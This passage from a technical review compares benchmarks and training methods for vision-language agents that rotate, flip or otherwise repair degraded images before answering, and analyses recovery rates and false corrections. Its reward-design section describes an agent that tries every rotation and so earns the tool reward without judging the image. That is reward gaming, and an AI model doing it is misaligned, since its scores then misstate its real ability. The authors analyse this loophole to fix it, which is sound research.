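Zhang and colleagues altered every source image in ten ways, which gave them 46,700 altered queries from 4,670 images. Besides rotating and flipping the images, they changed the brightness, added blur or noise, cropped them, put them in a mosaic with three unrelated pictures, pasted an object or a watermark over them, or showed them on a screen in a cluttered scene. They then compared four conditions:

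- **Original image:** the system searches with the untouched photo.
- **Altered image:** the system searches with the altered photo as it is.
- **Agent's correction:** a vision-language model looks at the altered photo and chooses from eight tools, which rotate, flip, change brightness, deblur, denoise, locate an object, crop, or cover an area in white. It can also choose to do nothing.
- **Perfect correction:** the researchers apply the right tool with the right setting.

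For rotations and flips, perfect correction restores the original image exactly. The score must then return to its original level, apart from random variation in the answers, so we learn nothing about the models from full recovery in this condition. Perfect correction is more informative when no tool can fully undo the damage. For cropped images, the perfect correction is to do nothing, because the missing part can't be recovered.

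### How much the search suffers

The main measure of the search is recall, the share of queries for which the passage containing the answer is among the five retrieved. These are the average drops that Zhang and colleagues report:

| Alteration | Drop in recall |
|---|---|
| Photo shown on a screen in a cluttered scene | 98.6% |
| Mosaic with three other pictures | 80.6% |
| Rotation | 49% |
| Flip | 33.5% |
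| Pasted object | 23.1% |
| Crop | 19.1% |
| Noise | 12.3% |
| Blur | 5.2% |
| Brightness | 4.7% |

The figures are probably relative to recall on the original images, since a drop of 98.6 percentage points would require almost perfect recall to begin with. Rotation reduces recall about ten times as much as a change in brightness does, although only the change in brightness can lose information.

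Flips do less harm than rotations here, but they did more harm in the reading tests by Guo and colleagues. One likely reason is that most of these photos show places and objects, such as lakes, that are still recognizable when mirrored. A third of the flipped images are mirrored left to right, and the other two thirds end up upside down. If mirroring had no effect and turning a photo upside down lowered recall by 49%, as the average rotation does, flips would lower recall by two thirds of that, or 32.7%. The measured drop is 33.5%. The match may be a coincidence, because the paper reports flips as one group.

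These losses occur in the retriever, so even a vision-language model that handled rotation perfectly would still receive the wrong passages. Three retrievers showed the same general pattern. Google Lens, a commercial image search service, also failed to identify a subject in an image rotated 180 degrees.

### How much the agents recovered

None of the untrained models came close to perfect correction. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, a small Gemini 2.5 model and several open models, including three sizes of Qwen3-VL. Even the stronger models improved only slightly on the altered images, and most of their gains came from rotations and flips. Some agents' corrections made their results worse on certain alterations, notably those of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, an older open model.

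The paper shows the main results for each model in charts. It gives exact figures for a much smaller, 25-question experiment in which the system searched with Google Lens. The system answered 14 questions correctly with the original images, and the table shows its scores in the other conditions.

| Alteration | Altered image | Perfect correction | Untrained agent | Fine-tuned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
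| Rotation | 11 | 13 | 8 | 12 |
| Flip | 10 | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| Crop | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| *Mean of all ten alterations* | 8.8 | 12.2 | 7.2 | 11.4 |

(The last row is calculated from the paper's results for each alteration. The averages printed in the paper differ slightly and don't match its own rows.)

For rotated images, the untrained agent's recovery share is (8 − 11) / (14 − 11), or −100%, which means its corrections did as much further harm as the rotation itself. Its share for flipped images is −50%. The fine-tuned agent's shares are 33% for rotated images and 50% for flipped ones.

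With only 25 questions, these percentages could easily be due to chance. Perfect correction of the rotated images produced 13 correct answers, one fewer than the original images, although the pictures were the same. Perfect correction of the mosaics produced 16, two more than the originals. It is therefore a warning sign, but not proof, of harm when an untrained agent gets two or three fewer answers right than with no correction.

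### Wrong tool or wrong setting

Zhang and colleagues found that most untrained models relied on a few tools whatever was wrong with the image, and often chose poor settings.

The prompt may have encouraged this. It contains a question about whether the image is rotated, flipped, too dark, too bright, blurry, noisy or in need of cropping, followed by a sample answer that rotates the image by 90 degrees and then brightens it. A model that tends to copy examples would rotate many images by 90 degrees.

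The parameter score counts a wrong tool as zero, so it has to be divided by the tool score to isolate the second kind of error:

accuracy of the setting when the tool is right = parameter score / tool score.

If an agent chose the rotation tool for 80% of rotated images and got both the tool and the angle right for 60%, it got the angle right 75% of the time when it chose the tool. Guessing among the three angles would be right 33% of the time. An agent that always recognised upside-down images but guessed the direction of sideways ones would be right 67% of the time.

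A wrong angle can also be worse than no repair, because it can leave a sideways page upside down. On OCRBench, the twelve models tested by Guo and colleagues averaged 86.9% on upright text, 65.5% on sideways text and 51.8% on upside-down text. If an agent turned every sideways page but guessed the direction, half the pages would end up upright and half upside down, for an average of about 69.4%. It would have repaired half of the pages and recovered only 18% of the lost accuracy. To gain anything at all, it would have to choose the right direction more than 39% of the time:

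(65.5 − 51.8) / (86.9 − 51.8) = 0.39.

GPT-4o's tendency to label most sideways photos "90" could therefore harm an agent's performance in V-QPP-Bench, where the agent can't look at the result and try again.

### When two repairs are equally good

The benchmark counts some correct tool choices as errors. Rotating an image by 180 degrees produces the same result as flipping it both horizontally and vertically, but the benchmark accepts only the tool that matches the researchers' record.

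Zhang and colleagues drew each rotation from three angles and each flip from three directions, with equal probability, so about 1,560 of the 4,670 rotated images and the same number of flipped images should be affected. An agent that repaired all the affected images perfectly with the rotation tool could score at most 67% for tool choice on flips. If it always used the flip tool on them instead, it could score at most 67% on rotations. Either way, a perfect agent can't average more than 83% over the two groups.

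The paper's scoring rules don't account for this. The paper says the settings were varied to avoid identical transformations within each type of alteration, but this doesn't prevent duplicates across types. For about one source image in nine, the rotated and flipped copies should be the same picture with two different "correct" tools.

The problem goes further with photos that contain no text. Suppose an agent turns every upside-down photo by 180 degrees and ignores mirroring. On the flipped images it would:

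- leave those flipped horizontally as they are, so they stay mirrored
- turn those flipped vertically the right way up, but leave them mirrored
- restore those flipped both ways exactly

The agent never uses the flip tool, so its tool score on flips is zero, but every photo still ends up upright. If mirroring hardly affects the search, which may be the case given the recall figures, the agent would recover nearly all of the loss. It would do badly on receipts, because the text on two thirds of the flipped ones would still be mirrored.

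Recall and the accuracy of the final answers are better measures of whether a correction worked, because they depend on the repaired image and not on how the agent produced it.

### Fine-tuning on 1,000 altered images

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to write the correct list of repair operations for each altered image. The training set had 1,000 examples, made from 100 source images in all ten altered versions. They tested the model on the remaining images. The trained model only repaired the image, and the original Qwen model answered the question, so any improvement had to come from the repair.

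Recall and answer accuracy rose for nearly all alterations, especially for rotations and for the mosaic and screen images. The trained model chose tools about as well as GPT-4o or better. It also had the highest parameter scores of any model on most alterations, but GPT-4o scored higher on rotations and flips.

So the small model learned to recognise that a photo needed rotating, but remained worse than GPT-4o at choosing how far. It had only 100 rotated images to learn from, about 33 for each angle. About 11 of the 100 source images also probably appeared twice as the same upside-down picture, once with the instruction to rotate it and once with the instruction to flip it. More data and consistent labels might close the gap, though *RotBench* fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on 1,000 photos and found the same weakness in telling 90 from 270 degrees.

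The conference slides by Zhang and colleagues add results for images with several alterations at once. The slides don't name the measure, but higher scores are better.

| Condition | One alteration | Three alterations | Five alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | 0.323 | 0.150 | 0.056 |
| Untrained agent | 0.310 | 0.152 | 0.062 |
| Fine-tuned agent | 0.368 | 0.200 | 0.097 |
| Perfect correction | 0.384 | 0.284 | 0.180 |

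With one alteration, the fine-tuned agent closed 74% of the gap between the score without correction and the score with perfect correction. It closed 37% of the gap with three alterations and 33% with five. The untrained agent scored slightly worse than no correction with one alteration and barely better with three or five. Even with perfect correction, the score with five alterations was less than half the score with one, presumably because some of the damage was permanent.

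A photo taken in a hurry may well be sideways, dark and blurred at once, so the results for images with several alterations are closer to ordinary use. The main benchmark applies only one alteration at a time, which the slides list as a limitation.

### When a correction tool pays

Every query in the main comparison needs correction, but in an app where most photos are already upright, the harm from false corrections can outweigh the benefit of a tool. A short formula gives the point at which this happens.

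Let p be the share of images that arrive rotated, r the share of those that the agent repairs, and f the share of upright images that it wrongly turns. If a repair gains as much accuracy as a wrong turn loses, call that amount G, the average change per image is

p × r × G − (1 − p) × f × G.

G appears in both terms, so it doesn't affect whether the tool helps. The tool raises accuracy only if

p × r > (1 − p) × f.

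In the invented example in section 1, 5% of images arrived rotated and the agent restored 70% of the lost accuracy. The limit on f is therefore 0.05 × 0.70 / 0.95, or 3.7%, and the agent's false-correction rate of 4% was slightly above it. The next table shows how the limit changes in other cases, also using invented figures.

| Share of images rotated | Limit on f if agent repairs 50% | If it repairs 70% | If it repairs 90% |
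|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

An agent can wrongly rotate some upright images and still do more good than harm. How many depends far more on how common rotated images are than on how well the agent repairs them. Even a careless agent helps when half the images are rotated. But when only 1% are, an agent that repairs nine in ten of them does more harm than good if it also rotates one in every 100 upright images.

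The formula also assumes that all mistakes do equal harm, which isn't true for text. In Guo and colleagues' OCRBench results, a quarter turn lowers the score by 21.4 points on average and a horizontal flip by 53.1. An agent that repaired sideways pages but sometimes mirrored upright ones would lose about 2.5 times as much from each mistake as it gained from each repair. If 5% of pages were sideways and the agent repaired 70% of them, the limit on f would fall from 3.7% to about 1.5%.

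An agent that can act several times has more chances to make mistakes. Guo and colleagues show an agent that turned an image upright with its first call, then kept calling orientation tools and left the image wrongly oriented. This counts as a failed repair in the formula and lowers r, although the agent's last mistake was to change an image that was already upright.

### How often agents turn upright images

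V-QPP-Bench could have measured f directly, because Zhang and colleagues included the original images partly to test whether models recognise a picture that needs no repair. However, their discussion of the results gives no rate of needless repairs. The training data for their fine-tuned model also contained no untouched images.

Cropped images are the nearest substitute for unaltered ones, since a cropped photo is still upright, only with a narrower view, and needs no correction. In the Google Lens experiment, the untrained agent lost one correct answer out of ten on cropped images, and the fine-tuned agent lost none. That is too little data to estimate a rate, and a needless repair doesn't always change the answer.

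*RotBench* gives some indication of how often a model would mistake an upright photo for a rotated one. GPT-5 made no such mistake on 50 photos, but a model with a true error rate of nearly 6% would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score, so 50 photos are too few to show that f is below 3.7%. GPT-4o misjudged 1% of the upright photos in the large set and 13% of those in the small, harder set, so its f could be above or below 3.7% depending on the pictures. Both models were also answering a direct question about rotation, which isn't the same as deciding whether to use a tool.

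Programs built only to detect orientation have more precise published figures. Goswami and colleagues trained the vision encoder of Phi-3.5-Vision, a small Microsoft model, to sort pages into the four orientations. The encoder was right for 96% of pages in their English test and 92% in their test of Indian languages. *PP-LCNet_x1_0_doc_ori*, a 7-megabyte document classifier, has an average accuracy of 99.06%, according to its model card.

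These are averages over all four orientations, so they don't give f either. But if a classifier is equally accurate at every orientation, with accuracy a, then r = a and f = 1 − a. The condition becomes

p × a > (1 − p) × (1 − a),

which simplifies to p > 1 − a. In other words, the classifier helps only if the share of rotated pages is larger than its error rate. At 96% accuracy, more than 4% of pages would have to arrive rotated. At 92% it would take more than 8%, and at 99.06% just under 1%. With 5% of pages rotated, the classifier by Goswami and colleagues would help slightly on the English documents and do harm on the Indian-language ones.

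A developer can improve on this by requiring stronger evidence before the software turns a page. If the classifier's training data contained equal numbers of pages in each orientation, its probabilities are based on every orientation being equally common. Suppose instead that 95% of incoming pages are upright and the other 5% are divided evenly among the three rotations. An upright page is then 57 times as common as a page with any particular rotation, so the software should turn a page only if the classifier rates that rotation as more than 57 times as probable as "upright". If it gives "90 degrees" a probability of 80% and "upright" 20%, the rotation is rated only 4 times as probable, and the software should leave the page alone.

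## Benchmarks in which the agent must choose among many image tools

The prompt in V-QPP-Bench includes a hint that something may be wrong with the picture. In several benchmarks for general image agents, most questions include no such hint. The agent gets a picture, a question and a way to edit the picture, and it has to notice any problem itself and decide whether to fix it. The difficulty may be a tiny detail or poor light instead of a rotation.

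Rotation is only a small part of each benchmark, and the benchmarks often combine it with other difficulties in a single score. The newest models in these results date from late 2025, so current agents may do better.

### Rotated text in TIR-Bench

*TIR-Bench* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,215 problems in 13 tasks. Two tasks involve rotation: reading rotated text and working out how to turn a picture upright. In the others, models read instruments, brighten dark photos, search large photos for small details, judge colours and proportions, count shapes, compare two pictures, find an odd character among hundreds of similar ones, and solve mazes, jigsaws and geometry problems.

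The rotated-text task uses 60 images from OCRBench. About half are upside down, and the rest are sideways, split between the two directions. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on both rotation tasks. PyVision is a system that lets GPT-4.1 write image-processing code, and DeepEyes is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to zoom in on parts of an image.

| Model | Rotated text, no tools | Rotated text, with tools | Turning upright, no tools | Turning upright, with tools |
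|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 8.3 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 77.3 |
| o4-mini | 8.3 | 53.3 | 26.7 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (with tools: PyVision) | 11.7 | 63.3 | 22.7 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (with tools: DeepEyes) | 48.3 | 41.7 | 9.3 | 12.0 |

With code, o3 read 32 of the 60 rotated images correctly, compared with 5 without it, even though nobody had told it that the text was rotated. The gain is far too large to be chance. DeepEyes did slightly worse than the model it was built from, but it has no rotation tool, and zooming in doesn't turn sideways text upright.

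A recovery share can't be calculated from these scores because the paper has no results for the same 60 images upright. The images also seem unusually hard, or the marking unusually strict. GPT-4o's OCRBench scores from section 2, weighted by TIR-Bench's mix of angles, would average about 55%, but it scored 10% here. The same calculation gives 69% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 25%. So o3's 53.3% could be close to its score on upright versions of these images, or well below it.

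Every image in this task needs turning, so the task doesn't measure false corrections.

### Trying angles and looking at the result

The other rotation task uses 75 photos. The model must choose the right rotation from a list, so it can tell from the question that something is wrong with the photo. Guessing would be right 16% of the time. The angles are finer than quarter turns, and RotBench found that GPT-4o judged arbitrary angles poorly.

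An agent with tools can try each rotation and keep the one that looks upright, and o3's rise from 33% to 77% is some of the best evidence that this works. However, some of o3's success with rotation may come from calculating with code rather than looking at rotated copies. On one jigsaw puzzle, it failed to match the pieces by eye, then used code to compare the edges in more than 36,000 arrangements.

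Li and colleagues then varied how the models could rotate a picture and how much encouragement they got. The models either supplied an angle to a ready-made rotation function or had to write the code themselves. The table shows the average number of calls per problem.

| Model | Function, question only | Function, with a reminder that it exists | Function, told to try the options | Own code, question only |
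|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 1.12 | 4.29 | 2.15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 1.15 | 4.68 | 1.32 |
| o4-mini | 0.07 | 1.52 | 2.87 | 3.43 |
| o3 | 0.33 | 1.57 | 3.59 | 6.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.09 | 0.25 |

Without a reminder, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 never called the function, even though the question was about rotation and the function only rotated images. Developers can't assume that a model will use a correction tool just because it's available.

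Most models were more accurate when told to try the options. The paper reports that newer models such as o3 make many more calls than GPT-4o, but this is true only for code. When told to try the options with the function, GPT-4o made more calls than o3 and was still less accurate, presumably because it was worse at recognising the upright copy.

### Transformed images in AdaptMMBench

*AdaptMMBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes images that need no correction and a perfect-correction condition, both of which TIR-Bench lacks. Its main comparison covers 1,300 questions about everyday photos, documents and charts, screenshots, school and university subjects, and mathematics. The published percentages imply that 260 of these questions use an image with changed orientation, brightness or contrast. The paper doesn't report rotation separately.

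Each model answers every question first with the image but no tools, then with optional tools, and finally with the original image plus a correctly repaired or enlarged version. The table shows the results on the 260 transformed images, in percent. The last column is calculated like a recovery share, but with perfect correction in place of the upright image.

| Model | Can correct such images? | No tools | Free to use tools | Perfect correction | Share of gap closed |
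|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 61.9 | 75.4 | 81.5 | 69% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 43.8 | 59.6 | 69.6 | 61% |
| PyVision | yes | 37.7 | 41.5 | 62.7 | 15% |
| Thyme | yes | 43.1 | 43.1 | 70.4 | 0% |
| DeepEyes v2 | yes | 46.5 | 43.1 | 74.2 | −13% |
| PixelReasoner | no | 41.2 | 55.4 | 69.6 | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | no | 45.0 | 49.2 | 76.9 | 13% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 closed well over half the gap without being told what was wrong. Thyme and DeepEyes v2, two small open models trained to use image tools, either did not improve or lost accuracy.

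PixelReasoner's result is a reason for caution because it closed half of the gap even though, according to the paper, it can't rotate or brighten an image. It may have gained by zooming in, or the prompt for the no-tools condition may have lowered its score there. Either could also explain part of GPT-5's gain. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examines more generally whether the scores that agents reach with tools result from having them.

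The documents and charts are the closest match to a receipt. On the 60 transformed ones, GPT-5 scored 60% without tools, 75% with them and 88% with perfect correction. Gemini 3 Pro scored 85%, 90% and 95%. Both closed about half of the gap. (The column headings in the paper's table for the transformed images appear to be in the wrong order. These figures follow the order that agrees with its main table.)

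In one published failure, GPT-5 tried several times to turn an image upright, never succeeded, and read "831K" as "83K".

### Was the model right to use a tool?

The AdaptMMBench team also scored each model's decision to use a tool. If a model got a question wrong without tools, they counted a tool as necessary for that model. If it got the question right, they counted a tool as unnecessary. GPT-5's decisions on the 1,300 questions were as follows:

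| | GPT-5 used a tool | GPT-5 used no tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool necessary | 482 (TP) | 50 (FN) |
| Tool unnecessary | 392 (FP) | 376 (TN) |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines the four counts into one number:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The score for deciding whether to use tools is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for decisions no better than chance. GPT-5 scored 0.41, the highest of the eleven models. Gemini 3 Pro gave more correct answers than GPT-5 but scored only 0.24, because it used tools on 703 of the 999 questions it could answer without them.

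Some models hardly decided question by question whether to use a tool. DeepEyes v2 used a tool on all but one question, while Thyme used one on only 40. *Act Wisely* (2026) describes near-constant tool use as common among open multimodal agents and calls it "blind tool-use reasoning".

The MCC is a poor guide to whether an agent corrects images sensibly. If a model can't read a sideways chart but guesses the right option, the benchmark counts rotating the chart as unnecessary, though any user would want the agent to do it. The score also doesn't depend on which tool the agent used, so zooming in on a sideways page counts as a good decision if the model had failed without tools. And there must have been some questions labelled as needing a tool that no tool could have helped with, because GPT-5 still got 11% of all questions wrong with perfect correction.

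Needless tool calls also caused few errors. GPT-5 got 277 questions wrong when it was free to use tools, and the team attributes 8.3% of those errors, about 23, to using a tool when none was needed. It made needless calls on 392 questions, so these calls led to a wrong answer on only about 6% of them. Using tools badly, such as by zooming in on the wrong area or applying the wrong transformation, caused far more of the errors (42.3%, about 117).

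That 6% doesn't measure the harm from a false correction as section 6 defined it, because many of the needless calls may have been harmless zooms. The benchmark could be used to measure that harm, since most of its images are untransformed, but the paper doesn't report how often models rotated them.

### Several operations in a row

*VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) contains 680 problems that usually require several image operations, chosen from a set of 32 in OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library. The reference solutions average five steps. Later steps often depend on earlier ones, so a wrong rotation can make the steps after it fail too.

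One category of 45 questions asks about fine details in images with geometric changes such as rotation or flipping. It doesn't separate the two. Each model answered without tools, then by writing code, then by calling ready-made tools. These are some of the scores, where one question is worth 2.2 points:

| Model | No tools | Own code | Ready-made tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.1 | 62.2 | 73.3 |
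| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.1 | 57.8 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.7 | 40.0 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.4 | 31.1 | 37.8 |
| o3 | 26.7 | 31.1 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 8.9 | 22.2 | 24.4 |
| DeepEyes v2 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| Thyme | 8.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

All eight Qwen3-VL models in the study improved with ready-made tools, while all four open models trained for tool use got worse. Each model's score changed by only a few questions, but the pattern matches results on AdaptMMBench, where Thyme and DeepEyes v2 also did not benefit. Training a model to call image tools evidently doesn't ensure that it can use them to undo a transformation.

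VTC-Bench also measures how many tool calls contributed to the final answer, by tracing back from the answer to the original image. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.2 made 13.2 calls per problem, of which 2.2 contributed, and Gemini 3 Pro made 5.0, of which 1.8 contributed. The paper treats the other calls as waste, which is too harsh on rotation. If an agent rotates the original image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and keeps the last copy, only one of its three calls counts, for an efficiency of 33%, even though it found the right angle by looking at the other two copies and rejecting them.

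Three of the models scored only modestly higher when told which tools the reference solution used. They still had to put the tools in order and choose the settings.

### OpenAI models and Gemini 2.5 Pro in VisualToolBench

The gain from tools also varies between companies' models. *Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisualToolBench, called IRIS in one version of the paper. In its 1,204 tasks, the model must find details in an image and often combine them with a calculation or a web search. The best model, GPT-5 with extended reasoning, passed 18.7% of the tasks.

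When the researchers removed the tools or weakened the instruction to use them, GPT-5's pass rate fell by roughly 11% to 14%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by 2.7% without tools. It is unclear from the discussion whether these figures are percentage points or proportions of the original score. GPT-5 normally passed 17.0% of the tasks, so its pass rate would have dropped to between 3% and 6% if they are percentage points, but only to about 15% if they are proportions.

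The paper suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on more work with tools, while Gemini relies on stronger visual perception. Gemini made only 1,082 tool calls, compared with 3,805 for GPT-5 and 6,004 for o3. In TIR-Bench, it rarely wrote code to rotate an image, whatever the prompt.

The choice of tasks may also have contributed. The VisualToolBench team kept a task only if at least two of three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed it. If Gemini had tools during that screening, the benchmark contains a disproportionate number of tasks on which its tool use went wrong, so removing the tools would tend to raise its score.

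This finding doesn't apply to rotation and flips. VisualToolBench counts how often models rotated or flipped an image, but its main results don't give accuracy for those cases. In VTC-Bench's category for geometric changes, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12 of 45 questions correctly without tools and 20 with ready-made tools, even though its overall score hardly changed. Turning a picture upright may therefore help a model that benefits little from image tools in general.

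### Are altered images a fair test?

In *AGENTVISTA*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2026) object to benchmarks that make tasks difficult by simplifying the picture or requiring unnatural uses of tools. They give the example of VisualToolBench, which they say prepares its images to suit particular operations. They accept that this tests image manipulation well, but argue that it replaces natural scenes with curated ones.

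The objection doesn't fit VisualToolBench well. The paper describes contributors supplying images and questions, and mentions no step in which anyone altered the images. The objection applies more clearly to TIR-Bench's rotated text and AdaptMMBench's transformed images, which researchers altered on purpose.

AgentVista's results partly support the objection. Its 209 tasks use unaltered photos, screenshots and diagrams. Access to image manipulation alone raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 38 correct answers to 42, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 28 to 36. Web and image search alone raised Gemini's to 55. Cropping was the most common image operation. Image tools therefore helped these two models far less on unaltered images than they helped o3 on rotated text.

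AgentVista isn't a representative sample of what people upload. It started with more than 300,000 images and removed those with little visual detail, including text-only screenshots. It then favoured tasks with many steps. This selection would probably have excluded a sideways receipt with a simple question about the total, so the benchmark can't show how often users need a rotation tool.

When a benchmark alters an image deliberately, the correction is known. AdaptMMBench records each transformation and keeps it mild enough to undo, so it can test whether the model answers correctly when given a repaired image. This separates failed repairs from questions that were too hard anyway. AgentVista has no such comparison. Its error analysis uses another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to read each agent's record and label what went wrong. The most common label, "visual misidentification", doesn't distinguish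 images the agent should have turned from images it simply misread.

The reply defends altered images only as a test of whether agents can correct them, not as a measure of how much a tool would help in an app.

For rotation, though, a benchmark can have both natural images and known corrections. People can see which way up most photos belong, so researchers could collect photos that reached an app sideways, have people mark the right orientation, and mix them with upright photos in the proportions that users send. This would measure both how often agents fix sideways photos and how often they wrongly rotate upright ones.

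## Training agents to undo transformations

Guo and colleagues say that most open image agents have learned mainly to crop and zoom. They argue that this shows little about whether models need tools, because cropping usually adds only 2% to 5% accuracy and reinforcement learning without tools can match that gain. Mirrored text should be a better test, since even large models read it badly and one operation corrects it.

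CodeVision, the method they published in December 2025, trains a model to find and apply that operation. The model writes code to edit the image, as section 1 described, and sees an error message if the code fails. Writing code avoids a problem with fixed lists of tools, where even renaming "crop" to "zoomin" can require retraining. It also lets the model use operations it wasn't taught. In one example, the trained model brightened an image, raised its contrast, cropped it, rotated it and sharpened it, although three of those operations never appeared in its reinforcement learning data.

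### How CodeVision learns

Training starts with about 5,000 worked examples written by GPT-5, which received the name of the right tool in advance. Some need one tool, some need several, and some need none. Others contain a deliberate mistake, such as a wrong tool or a missing import, which GPT-5 then had to correct. The model learns to predict each example one token at a time by minimising

L = −Σ m<sub>t</sub> log p(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub><t</sub>),

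where y<sub>t</sub> is the next token, x is the question with its images, and m<sub>t</sub> is 1 for reasoning, tool calls and answers and 0 for everything else. The zeros keep the model from learning to write the user's questions or the tool's output.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 40,000 items. The model attempts each item eight times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Guo and colleagues removed items that the model always or never got right, because when all eight scores are equal, no attempt is above average. Each remaining item is labelled with the required operation: one of the three turns, one of the two flips, a crop, or none.

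The score for an attempt is

R = R<sub>outcome</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> Σ R<sub>strategy</sub> − β<sub>2</sub> P<sub>cost</sub>.

In words, the model earns points for its answer and for using the right tools, and loses points for wasteful or unjustified steps.

- R<sub>outcome</sub> is 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for the correct format.
- R<sub>strategy</sub> shares 1 point among the required tools. A turn or flip earns its share once, and a crop earns more the better it overlaps the target. The weight β<sub>1</sub> is 1.
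- P<sub>cost</sub> counts up to three faults: making at least two more tool calls than the number of required tools, rotating or flipping an image that needs no tool, and answering correctly after cropping the wrong area. Each costs 0.5 points, the value of β<sub>2</sub>.

The training also gives a bonus, of unstated size, for using exactly the required tools in the right order. A smaller reward encourages optional tools, such as contrast enhancement, when attempts with the tool succeed more often than those without it and at most one attempt without it succeeds. If three of four attempts with the tool succeed and one of four without it does, the measured benefit is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which the training multiplies by 0.2.

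The penalties are meant to prevent the failure described in section 6, where an agent that Guo and colleagues had trained without penalties turned an image upright, spoiled it with further tool calls, and then answered wrongly. This could happen because an agent that tries all three rotations is certain to include the required one, so it earns the tool reward without having to judge what the image looks like.

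These are the scores for four possible attempts at an image that needs a 90-degree turn, leaving out the bonus of unstated size:

| What the agent does | Score without penalties | Score with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the image upright, answers correctly | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Leaves it sideways, answers correctly | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Turns it upright, makes two or more further turns, answers wrongly | 1.1 | 0.6 |
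| Leaves it sideways, answers wrongly | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Without penalties, an agent that spoils a corrected image and answers wrong gets the same reward as one that reads the sideways text correctly. The penalty makes the first agent's reward smaller, but it is still larger than the reward for answering wrong without using a tool.

The reward also discourages trial and error, which might suit models that can't tell the two sideways directions apart (see section 3). One extra call carries no penalty, but an agent that uses it loses the bonus for an exact sequence. The tool reward also requires a specific named operation. If an image needs a 90-degree turn, an agent might turn it by 270 degrees, see that it is upside down, and then give it a half turn. The image is now upright, but the agent never used "rotate90", so on a literal reading of the rule it earns no tool reward.

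### How much accuracy CodeVision restores

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the 8B and 32B "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL this way. The table shows the 7B model's OCRBench scores before and after training, then the recovery share for all three models. The ceiling for each share is that model's score on upright images before training (86.4 for the 7B model).

| Transformation | 7B before | 7B after | 7B recovery | 8B recovery | 32B recovery |
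|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 70.2 | 72.3 | 13% | 78% | 80% |
| 180° | 58.0 | 73.1 | 53% | 80% | 67% |
| 270° | 71.7 | 75.2 | 24% | 76% | 73% |
| Horizontal flip | 32.4 | 65.1 | 61% | 71% | 83% |
| Vertical flip | 17.0 | 67.4 | 73% | 78% | 75% |
| *Mean of the five* | 49.9 | 70.6 | 57% | 76% | 76% |

The two larger models recovered about three quarters of the loss on every transformation. The 7B model nearly matched them on vertical flips but gained almost nothing on quarter turns.

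It may be guessing the direction, which would leave half the sideways pages upright and half upside down. With the untrained 7B model's scores for those two orientations, that gives

0.5 × 86.4 + 0.5 × 58.0 = 72.2,

very close to the measured 72.3 for 90-degree turns and a little below the 75.2 for 270-degree turns. *RotBench* found the same base model unable to tell these two angles apart even after fine-tuning. But an agent that simply left most sideways pages alone would also score in the low seventies, and the paper doesn't report which operations the agent chose for each transformation.

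On ChartQAPro, the mean recovery shares are 54%, 60% and 107%. A share above 100% can't come from undoing the transformation alone. Before training, the 32B model scored 52.3 on upright charts. After training, it scored between 52.8 and 54.7 on transformed charts and 57.4 on upright ones, so it had become better at answering chart questions in general. The trained model still scores 3.7 points lower on average on transformed charts than on upright ones.

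The trained 8B model scored 50.3 on upright charts, but its scores on the five kinds of transformed chart were oddly similar, between 38.0 and 39.7. If the remaining loss came from random failures to correct charts, vertical flips should have by far the lowest score, because the untrained model scored 13.9 on those and 32.8 on 90-degree turns. The agent may fail to correct 90-degree turns more often, or using the tool may lower its accuracy even when the correction works, for instance because the conversation then contains two versions of the chart.

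All three models scored slightly higher on upright OCRBench images after training, so they can't have been wrongly correcting large numbers of them. Smaller numbers are harder to rule out, because giving 5% of upright images a needless quarter turn would lower the 7B model's score by only about 0.8 points, the same amount its upright score rose. In section 6's example, where 5% of images arrive rotated and the agent repairs 70% of them, even a 5% false-correction rate would do more harm than good.

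### Small text in a turned photo

The largest gains came on MVToolBench, a test Guo and colleagues built to require two tools. Each photo has been rotated or flipped in one of the five ways and contains text that covers a tiny part of the image (under 0.01% for single words). The questions give no hint about where the text is. An agent has to turn the photo upright, find the text, and enlarge it.

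| Base model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.1 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 19.7 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 28.6 | 65.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32.6 and GPT-4o 8.5. But CodeVision had a considerable advantage because its training resembled the test. The test photos come from HierText, which also supplied some of its worked training examples. Training and test used the same five transformations, and the training examples that required cropping had the same 0.01% limit on text size. The paper doesn't mention keeping the test photos out of the training set.

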